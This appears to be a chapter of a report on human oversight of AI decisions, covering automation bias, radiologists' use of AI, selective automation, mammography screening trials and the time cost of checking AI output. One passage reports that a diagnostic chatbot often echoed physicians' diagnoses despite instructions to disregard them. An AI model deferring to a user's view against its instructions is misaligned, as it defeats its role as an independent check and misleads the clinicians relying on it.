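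Automation neglect is the opposite mistake, giving an AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Reducing one mistake doesn't by itself reduce the other. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Both groups gave their own answer before seeing advice. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in only 3.9%, but the cadets were about as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice. An employer who tests only whether staff reject bad advice would miss automation neglect.

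### Counting the same evidence twice

An overseer who reads the same scan or document as the AI can go wrong by treating the AI's conclusion as independent evidence. Similarly, when two people both see a cat in the same blurred photograph, their reports aren't independent, because if the blur misled one of them, it may well have misled the other.

The experiment with 227 radiologists mentioned in the previous section suggests that they made this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had them read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment had a two-by-two design, in which the researchers varied two kinds of information separately:

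| | Without AI predictions | With AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Without clinical history** | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| **With clinical history** | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had access only to the X-ray and gave a probability for each condition. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history.

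By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history did help, bringing their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

The gains and losses from AI predictions cancelled out on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

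To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked with odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and took logarithms so that separate pieces of evidence can be added up:

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × the AI's evidence

An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both their own evidence and the AI's, counting as the AI's evidence only what it adds to their own view. The radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which is automation neglect. This alone would only have made the gains smaller, because giving good advice too little weight still moves a person in the right direction. But the model fitted best with the added assumption that the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, which can move a person in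 the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance of disease, while the AI's estimate is 30%. If the AI's estimate reflects everything useful in the image and the radiologist has no other information, the radiologist should lower their estimate to 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will raise their own, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the weights in the formula, it rises to 59%.

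This fits the experiment's results. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised radiologists' estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered theirs. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, since a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The radiologists did have something to add. A statistical formula combining their readings with the AI's would have scored slightly higher than the AI alone, at 0.88 rather than 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI is an older system that reads only images. A newer one that also read the patient's history would leave the radiologist with less to add. The radiologist and the AI would also share more evidence, so double counting could become more of a problem.

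### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued in a medical commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, that human vigilance is an unreliable safeguard and that better design should support it. In one popular design, people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This makes them work through the problem themselves, and it should keep them from anchoring, which means starting from the AI's answer and adjusting it too little. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance on AI. But decisions may not improve overall, because people who have committed to an answer may also find it harder to accept good advice.

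*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is the collaborative chatbot trial described in the previous section, and it also compared the two orders directly. Seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Some saw the chatbot's analysis first, while the others gave their own answers first and could then revise them. In both groups, the chatbot could also compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on where they differed.

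Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who made their own judgement first scored 82%. The difference could be due to chance, with a plausible range from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

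The AI's own answers averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score. The trial therefore found no sign that the physicians improved on the AI, whether they or the AI went first.

The order affected the AI as well. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses also appeared on the AI's list in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when the physician's answers were already in the conversation. The AI sometimes followed the physician even though it had been instructed to disregard those answers. An AI that copies the physician is of little use as a check, so the obvious fix is to have it analyse the case before anyone gives it the physician's answer, even if the physician sees the result only later.

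Everett and colleagues' trial mostly shows how people use a good AI, because they did not plant errors in its advice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI breaks down. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers made it less reliable with every block of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

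Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At first, the participants did worse than the AI. Later, when the AI was failing, they did better than it did but worse than people working without AI.

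Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall, and it may have made things worse in the last block, when the AI was always wrong. In that block, participants who judged first got 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The judge-first group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate from block to block, but participants then changed correct answers to agree with the AI.

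Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, which suggests they doubted themselves first. After the experiment, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

The experiment was small, and few real systems would fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, which may have confused people regardless of the AI's advice. The lower score for judging first is therefore weak evidence that the method does harm. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that making an independent judgment first is enough to protect people from a failing AI.

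*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a broader comparison with a similar result, a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other. Because this compares different studies, something other than the order may explain the difference.

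Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer may still be worth the time, for example because it keeps them in practice. It also leaves a record of their first and final judgments. If an employer later learns the right answers, it can use that record to check how often people dropped a correct view after seeing the AI's answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

### Explanations and warnings

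The evidence is mixed on whether explanations from an AI help people check its work. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, explanations can increase over-reliance on the AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch.

Dell'Acqua's model helps explain this. A useful explanation reduces the effort of checking. If an AI reports a figure from a contract and links to the clause it came from, a checker can confirm it in seconds. If it gives three fluent paragraphs in support of a diagnosis, the checker has more to read but is no closer to knowing whether the diagnosis is right, and the explanation may only make the answer more persuasive. The same reasoning applies to corrections. In the experiment with 2,784 people, extra work discouraged participants from fixing mistakes, so a "reject" button that opens a long form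 will probably lower the hit rate.

A warning on doubtful cases shows the checker where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. The design partly resembles that of the earlier trial in Pakistan, but here both groups got the same flawed advice, and only one got help spotting the flaws.

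That help consisted of a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and a score for each recommendation, shown with a red, amber or green light. The score was based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians with this help scored 7.6 points higher than those without it (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9 points).

This is the most encouraging result among the trials described here. Qazi and colleagues call the help a nudge, which usually means a change in how a choice is presented. But the traffic light also gave the physicians new information, because three other models had in effect checked the answer. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure, or show whether the physicians added anything to what the three models could have done alone.

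The test conditions also favoured the warning, because half of the recommendations were wrong and a warning was often justified. If an AI makes 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, a light that catches every error but has a 5% false alarm rate will turn red about 55 times, and about 50 of those warnings will be false. People who see that many false warnings may start to ignore them. The light can also be green when the answer is wrong, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Four models that agree would then be no more independent than the radiologist and the AI that looked at the same X-ray.

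### Training with planted errors

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. Some indirect evidence supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. The radiologists in Dratsch's study began with ten correct suggestions in a row, nearly the opposite of the recommended training, and many then followed incorrect ones.

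A little practice with ordinary cases is unlikely to teach people to catch an AI's errors. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study judged eight practice applications with their AI and learned after each one whether they had been right. An AI that is right 85% of the time makes about one mistake in eight cases, which is hardly enough to learn what its mistakes look like. Planting more errors in the practice cases gives people more to learn from, but someone who trains with an AI that is wrong half the time may expect the same at work and raise many false alarms once errors are rare.

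An alternative is to plant errors in the real work, so that errors never become very rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines this idea for visual search, but notes that many earlier attempts to stop people missing rare targets had little success. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people missed fewer rare targets when they were more motivated, and when researchers gave them false feedback on their performance. An employer could hardly mislead staff about their performance for long, but planted errors would allow it to give them true feedback.

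Planted errors also let an employer measure a checker's hit rate. Normally nobody knows how many errors a checker has missed, but the employer knows how many it planted. If an AI makes 5 errors in 1,000 outputs and the employer plants 15 more, errors become four times as common. A checker with a hit rate of 60% will catch about 9 of the planted errors, and the employer has to remove the other 6 before they reach anyone.

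If reviewers catch 60% of 15 planted errors, their true catch rate could be about 25 percentage points higher or lower. After 10,000 outputs and 150 planted errors, the margin shrinks to about 8 points. Even then, the figure is only useful if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the AI's own.

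## Which cases should a person handle or check?

In the previous section's opening example, a checker read 1,000 outputs to catch 3 errors, so almost all of the checking time went on outputs that were fine. People could instead look at only some of the cases. The table lists the main ways to divide the work.

| What people check | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Checking time on every case | Errors the checker overlooks |
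| Cases the AI is unsure of | Less checking, plus the work of measuring how reliable the AI's confidence is | Errors the AI makes with confidence |
| High-stakes cases | Less checking, plus the work of rating the stakes in advance | Frequent small errors, and serious cases that nobody recognised as serious |
| A random sample | A small, fixed amount of time | Nearly every error outside the sample |
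| Everything, with the AI as a second reader | One human reading per case, plus time to settle disagreements | Errors that both readers miss, or that the person settling a disagreement lets through |

### High-stakes cases and random samples

Suppose a check takes £3 of staff time and catches 60% of errors. An AI gets 10% of refund decisions wrong, at £20 a mistake. Each check then prevents an average loss of £1.20 (0.6 × 0.10 × £20), which is less than it costs. The same AI is wrong in only 1% of its decisions to close an account, but each mistake costs £5,000. Each of those checks prevents a loss of £30, so the firm should check the closures and leave the refunds alone, even though the AI is far more accurate on closures. (False alarms would lower both figures.)

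Someone has to sort the cases by their stakes beforehand, and the rule can fail if they sort them wrongly. For example, a firm that sorts complaints by category might treat one about a late parcel as trivial, and nobody would read the last line, where the customer mentions that the parcel contained insulin.

Checking a small random sample of outputs catches few errors. If an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a person checks 200 at random, they will see one error on average and miss the other 49. The chance that the sample contains no errors at all is 37% (0.995²⁰⁰). Even then, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%, three times the actual rate in this example.

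Sampling covers every kind of case, including those everyone believed were safe. Any other way of checking only some cases leaves a group that nobody looks at, and sampling that group is often the quickest way to find out what is going wrong there.

### When to automate a case

Under selective automation, the AI decides some cases alone and the rest go to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, work out where to draw the line for yes-or-no decisions. The version they released in August 2026 also estimates how the line moves as AI improves. Their method has five steps:

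1. Calibrate the AI. For each case, the AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes. Among cases with an x of 0.7, the answer should be yes 70% of the time. If it is yes only 60% of the time, the organisation relabels those cases as 0.6.
2. Show people x, let them decide, and record how often they are right at each value of x. This is V(x), the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing the AI's probability.
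3. Work out how often the AI would be right alone. It answers yes if x is above 0.5 and no if x is below, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The notation for this is max(x, 1 − x).
4. Automate a case when max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and give the other cases to people.
5. Count how often each value of x occurs, and use the counts to predict the accuracy of the whole arrangement before trying it.

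In an invented example, when x is 0.95, the AI alone is right 95% of the time and people are right 88% of the time, so the organisation should automate these cases. When x is 0.6, the AI alone is right 60% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, so people should handle these cases.

If the AI has a 95% chance of being right on 700 of 1,000 cases and a 60% chance on the other 300, it would get 845 right alone, and people who saw its probabilities would get 826 right. If the AI handled the 700 cases and people handled only the other 300, they would get 875 right in total, 665 from the AI and 210 from people.

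People who perfectly used the AI's probability estimate would never do worse than the AI, because they could follow it whenever they had no better information. Automating a case therefore improves accuracy only if people are bad at combining the AI's estimate with their own judgment. If training could fix that, automation would no longer improve accuracy, though it would still save time.

V(x) also determines how much to tell people about the cases they keep. Suppose half of those cases have an x of 0.5 and half have an x of 0.7. An organisation could give people the exact figure for each case or say 0.6 for every case. Exact figures are better if the average of V(0.5) and V(0.7) is higher than V(0.6), which is true when the curve of V bends upwards. The curve could bend the other way if people stopped making an effort whenever the AI seemed confident, which was Dell'Acqua's worry about recruiters,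 and vaguer information would then give better results.

The method assumes that V depends only on x, not on the wording of the AI's message or the mix of cases that people receive. Agarwal and colleagues tested this assumption by using V to predict the accuracy of arrangements they had not yet tried.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 members of the American public each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each right answer. About 65% of the statements were true.

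Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but participants did much better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. They were right 62% of the time when the AI's probability estimate, x, was 0.5 and it could only guess. They would have done better to accept the AI's answer when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

The second stage, in September 2024, had 2,000 new participants. Each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The researchers had predicted each policy's accuracy from the first stage.

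| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
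| People decide everything without the AI's help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest miss was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people, which the method doesn't allow for. This error could be larger in a job where people and the AI rely on the same evidence.

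The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so dividing the cases produced synergy. People who saw the AI's probability and decided every case themselves did not beat the AI. This supports what the meta-analyses suggest, that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of the work.

When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its view of the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A probability near 0.5 gives a person little useful information. Hiding the AI's view also saved time. Averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided, people spent 16 seconds per statement when they decided only the uncertain cases without the AI's help, and 20 seconds when they had its help. They spent about 45 seconds when they decided every case with its help.

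Showing people the AI's probability was more useful when they had to decide every case, as some laws require. In that setup, it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, and a three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability.

Asking people for their own probability estimates and combining them with the AI's by formula would also have added almost nothing to accuracy. The best formula the researchers could build was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best policy they tested.

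Participants fell short mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the weight participants gave to the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the previous section instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight. So the same rule for dividing cases can be right for different reasons, and training that helps one group of overseers may not help another.

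These participants were also not professional fact-checkers. Without the AI, they were right 68.9% of the time, compared with about 65% if they had called every statement true. Experts would have a higher V(x) and should keep more of the cases.

### The same task with a better AI

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They ran it with web search on 5,000 of the statements and reused the V(x) they had measured in 2024, so they didn't need new participants.

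GPT-5.6 Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. With the best division of cases, people would decide 13.9% of the statements and accuracy would rise to 86.7%. With GPT-4o on the same statements, people would decide 45.5% and raise accuracy from 73.3% to 75.7%. People would therefore handle about 35 statements for each extra right answer with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o. If people decided every statement after seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's output, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

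On this task, people add almost nothing to the accuracy of a strong model, and putting a person in charge of every decision makes the results worse. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability of 0.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. They might not, because the statements on which a better model is still uncertain could also be harder for people, and then people would add even less.

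The answer key is also in doubt. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all the disagreements, the model's true error rate would be closer to 5% than 14%. Twenty statements are too few to rely on, but organisations that measure an AI against past human decisions may have the same problem.

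### One reader or two in breast screening

The largest test of selective checking comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an estimate that a second reading finds only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The second reading doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

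The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used AI to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

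A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the study used selective checking rather than selective automation. Jessie Gommers, the final report's first author, told ecancer in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the study does not support replacing radiologists with AI.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of readings and the cancers found. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear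 screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

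Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without raising more false alarms. The researchers did not time the work, so the percentage of time saved may be different.

### What non-inferiority shows

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed mainly to show that the new procedure was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the lighter workload. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The procedure met the criterion because the upper limit of that interval was below 1.20.

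This makes an increase of more than 18% unlikely. It doesn't establish that interval cancers fell, because the range runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. ecancer reported that AI support reduces these cancers by 12%, but that is only the central estimate, and the difference (82 women compared with 93) could easily be due to chance.

The 20% limit also reflects a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. From a starting rate of 1.76 per 1,000, it allows about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Someone who considers that too many would not find the result reassuring enough, even though the best estimate is that there were fewer interval cancers.

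The evidence on sensitivity is stronger, because that difference was statistically significant. Still, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused any harm. Hernström and colleagues found more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, with AI than without it (68 compared with 45). It is somewhat reassuring that the increase did not include the lowest-grade ones, which are the least likely to need treatment. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, none of the trial's reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

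The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the marks on the images. It was run in one country, with one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use the method.

### The low-risk mammograms

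An obvious next step would be to let the AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms alone. The interim results give some idea of how much work this would save and how many cancers it could miss.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If radiologists had not read the exams with scores of 1 to 7, they would have done about a third as many readings as they did with AI, but they would have missed up to 6 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists also recalled some women for further tests because the women had reported symptoms, such as a lump, so a person would still need to look at those cases.

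Leaving the low-risk mammograms unread would miss six cancers, but radiologists could spend the time on other patients. At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would need about 100 hours to find one cancer in the low-risk group. In the same time, a radiologist reading mammograms with scores of 8 or 9 would find more than 20 cancers, although those mammograms already have one reader and a second would find far fewer additional cancers.

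A radiologist who reads low-risk mammograms alone also faces an extreme form of the rare-error problem from the previous section. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence the readers and designed the trial to use that influence. They thought radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. This is the criterion shift that makes people miss rare targets. The arrangement works only if the scores are right, so that the shift does most of its harm where there are few cancers to miss.

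### AI as one of two readers

In another design, the AI replaces one of the two radiologists for every mammogram, and another human reading, called arbitration, settles disagreements. If two readers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, at least one of them will catch 84%, but if they miss the same errors, the second reader adds nothing. If each also raises false alarms on 5% of correct cases, and these are unrelated, at least one reader would flag almost 10% of correct cases, which arbitration would have to sort out.

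The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this design in practice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many, which was also non-inferior. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one radiologist plus AI recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists.

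Arbitration uses up part of the time that AI saves. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that replacing one of the two original readers with AI would cut first and second readings by people by 46% but increase arbitration readings by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The totals imply that the study counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, which puts the saving in readers' time at 32%. Simulations on past cases can underestimate how much arbitration a real service will need, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

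Arbitrators can also reject correct AI findings. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers settled 8,732 disputed cases from 50,000 women at two British screening centres. They correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women whose cancer was found later, between screenings or at the next one. The final result was still non-inferior to that of two human readers. An AI's ability to catch what people miss is useful only if the person who settles the disagreement can see that the AI was right, and the study suggests that better explanations might help with this.

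### When the AI's confidence is wrong

All of this depends on the AI's probabilities or scores being accurate. In the invented example, the organisation automated cases with an x of 0.95 because people were right only 88% of the time. If the AI is right in only 85% of those cases, people would handle them better.

Agarwal and colleagues regard calibration as a fairly weak requirement, since anyone with enough past cases and right answers can correct the AI's probabilities. Their experiment had about 42,000 labelled statements to draw on, but many workplaces have no such record, and the correction can go out of date. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model in clinical use that scored only 0.63 in an independent test, where guessing would score 0.5. Its users had not noticed the problem in their daily work.

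An update to the software can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the kind of system used in MASAI. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer, better version gave it to 93.5%. An organisation that divides cases by score should therefore measure again what the scores mean after each update.

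Even a perfectly calibrated AI makes some confident errors. If it decides 1,000 cases at an x of 0.95, about 50 decisions will be wrong and nobody will check them. In breast screening, both versions of the software gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under the MASAI rule only one person would have read the mammograms for more than half of these cancers. Some of the cancers grew after the screening, so nobody could have seen them on the mammogram, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

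It doesn't follow that people should check the confident cases. In the invented example, people would make 120 errors in the same 1,000 cases, so letting them decide would more than double the errors. The objection is stronger when the AI's errors are much more harmful than people's, or when they all affect the same group. An AI can be right 95% of the time overall and still be wrong about most customers with an unusual type of contract. The average and a small random sample would both hide this, but a larger sample from each group would reveal it.

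It is therefore sensible to combine selective automation with checks on a sample of the automated cases, but the sample needs a better standard than an ordinary checker's opinion. If a person is right 88% of the time on cases where the AI is right 95% of the time, most disagreements between them will be the person's mistakes. In MASAI, the standard could be cancer diagnoses over the following two years. Elsewhere, it might be the judgment of an expert panel or a later outcome, such as whether a loan was repaid.

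### When people get only the hard cases

Selective automation also changes people's work by taking away the easy cases. In the fact-checking experiment, people scored 73.5% on the full mix of cases, but the predicted accuracy on the cases left to them was only about 64%. A manager who compared these figures might wrongly conclude that the staff had got worse.

Hard cases make it easier to stay attentive. When x is 0.6, the AI's answer is wrong 40% of the time, so people handling these cases have no reason to expect the next answer to be right. People often miss rare errors, but this is mainly a problem for those who check everything or read the low-risk cases.

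But nobody knows whether V(x) would stay the same after a person had handled only hard cases for months. Participants in the fact-checking experiment judged only eight statements under each policy, in one session. People might improve with practice, or they might tire and lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. The strain also matters for job quality.

An organisation could mix some easy cases back into people's work. In the invented example, a person is 7 percentage points less likely than the AI to decide an easy case correctly, so moving 50 of them from the AI to a person would result in about 3 or 4 fewer right decisions. The organisation could avoid this loss by having the person judge those 50 without seeing the AI's answer and letting the AI's decision stand unless an expert review overturned it. The same 50 cases could then add variety to people's work and serve as the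 random sample of automated decisions.

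## How much of the time AI saves goes into checking?

AI saves time only if instructing it, checking its output and repairing its mistakes together take less time than doing the task oneself. Only some outputs need repair, so the repair time counts in proportion to how often that happens:

time with AI = instructing + checking + (chance of repair × repair time)

For example, a person might need 60 minutes to write a report without AI. If the person spends 5 minutes instructing the AI and 20 minutes checking its draft, and one draft in four needs 40 minutes of repair, the average is 5 + 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 35 minutes, which saves 25 minutes. If checking takes 35 minutes and half of the drafts need repair, the average is 5 + 35 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 minutes, and the AI saves no time.

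Before any checking, the AI appears to save 55 minutes in both cases, which is the hour minus the five minutes spent on instructions. Checking and repair take 30 of those minutes in the first case and all 55 in the second.

A more accurate AI needs fewer repairs, but people may spend just as long checking it. If the first AI never made a mistake and the person still checked for 20 minutes, the report would take 25 minutes, and the work would be only 2.4 times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this limit to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But if an expert reviews every output, the review time alone limits GPT-5 to 3.6 times the expert's speed. If the expert also redoes the failed work, the GDPval paper's estimate is 1.12 to 1.39 times the expert's speed, which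 saves 11% to 28% of the time.

The time AI saves is hard to measure in real work. The AI evaluator METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo reanalysed the 246 tasks and found that AI may have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them. METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now, but its newer experiment gave no reliable figure, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

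### Errors that the check misses

The break-even rule leaves out the consequences of errors that nobody finds. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it without checking and finishes in 6. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes but leaves the two wrong figures for somebody else to deal with.

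Lijo therefore calculates how expensive a missed error would have to be to cancel out the saving:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra missed errors per task

The AI in the first case saved 25 minutes per report. Suppose that, with the AI, 5 more reports in every 100 go out with an error than when people write them by hand. The AI is then worth using only if a missed error takes less than 25 ÷ 0.05 = 500 minutes to fix.

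Lijo uses similar reasoning to work out how long a person should check. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but 600 minutes to clean up if it goes undetected. Finding it saves 590 minutes, so checking is worth starting if the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The person should then continue until the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%.

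If the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts, this takes about 12 minutes. If it makes errors in 1%, it takes less than a minute. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is so good that checking isn't worth the time. Making errors easier to find is one way to let fewer of them out.

Trusting the AI too much can do more harm than trusting it too little. If the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts and the person believes the rate is 1%, they save about 12 minutes per draft but miss enough extra errors that the total loss is about 33 minutes. Someone who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is loses only about 7 minutes. These exact figures hold only if each further minute of checking is equally likely to find a remaining error. Otherwise the figures change, but people who trust the AI too much still tend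 to work faster and miss more errors.

### When reviewers can't keep up

In many organisations, one person produces a draft and another reviews it. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 items a week and staff produce 80 drafts. If AI doubles the number of drafts to 160, finished work rises only from 80 to 100 items, or 25%, and another 60 drafts join the queue every week. After ten weeks, the queue holds 600 drafts, which is six weeks of reviewing. (A similar limit applies to one person who supervises several AI agents.)

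Producing drafts faster would only make the queue longer. To review all 160 drafts, the organisation has to find more reviewers, cut the time per review by 37.5%, or automate some reviews.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

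The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The order had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. After nine months, it had roughly doubled.

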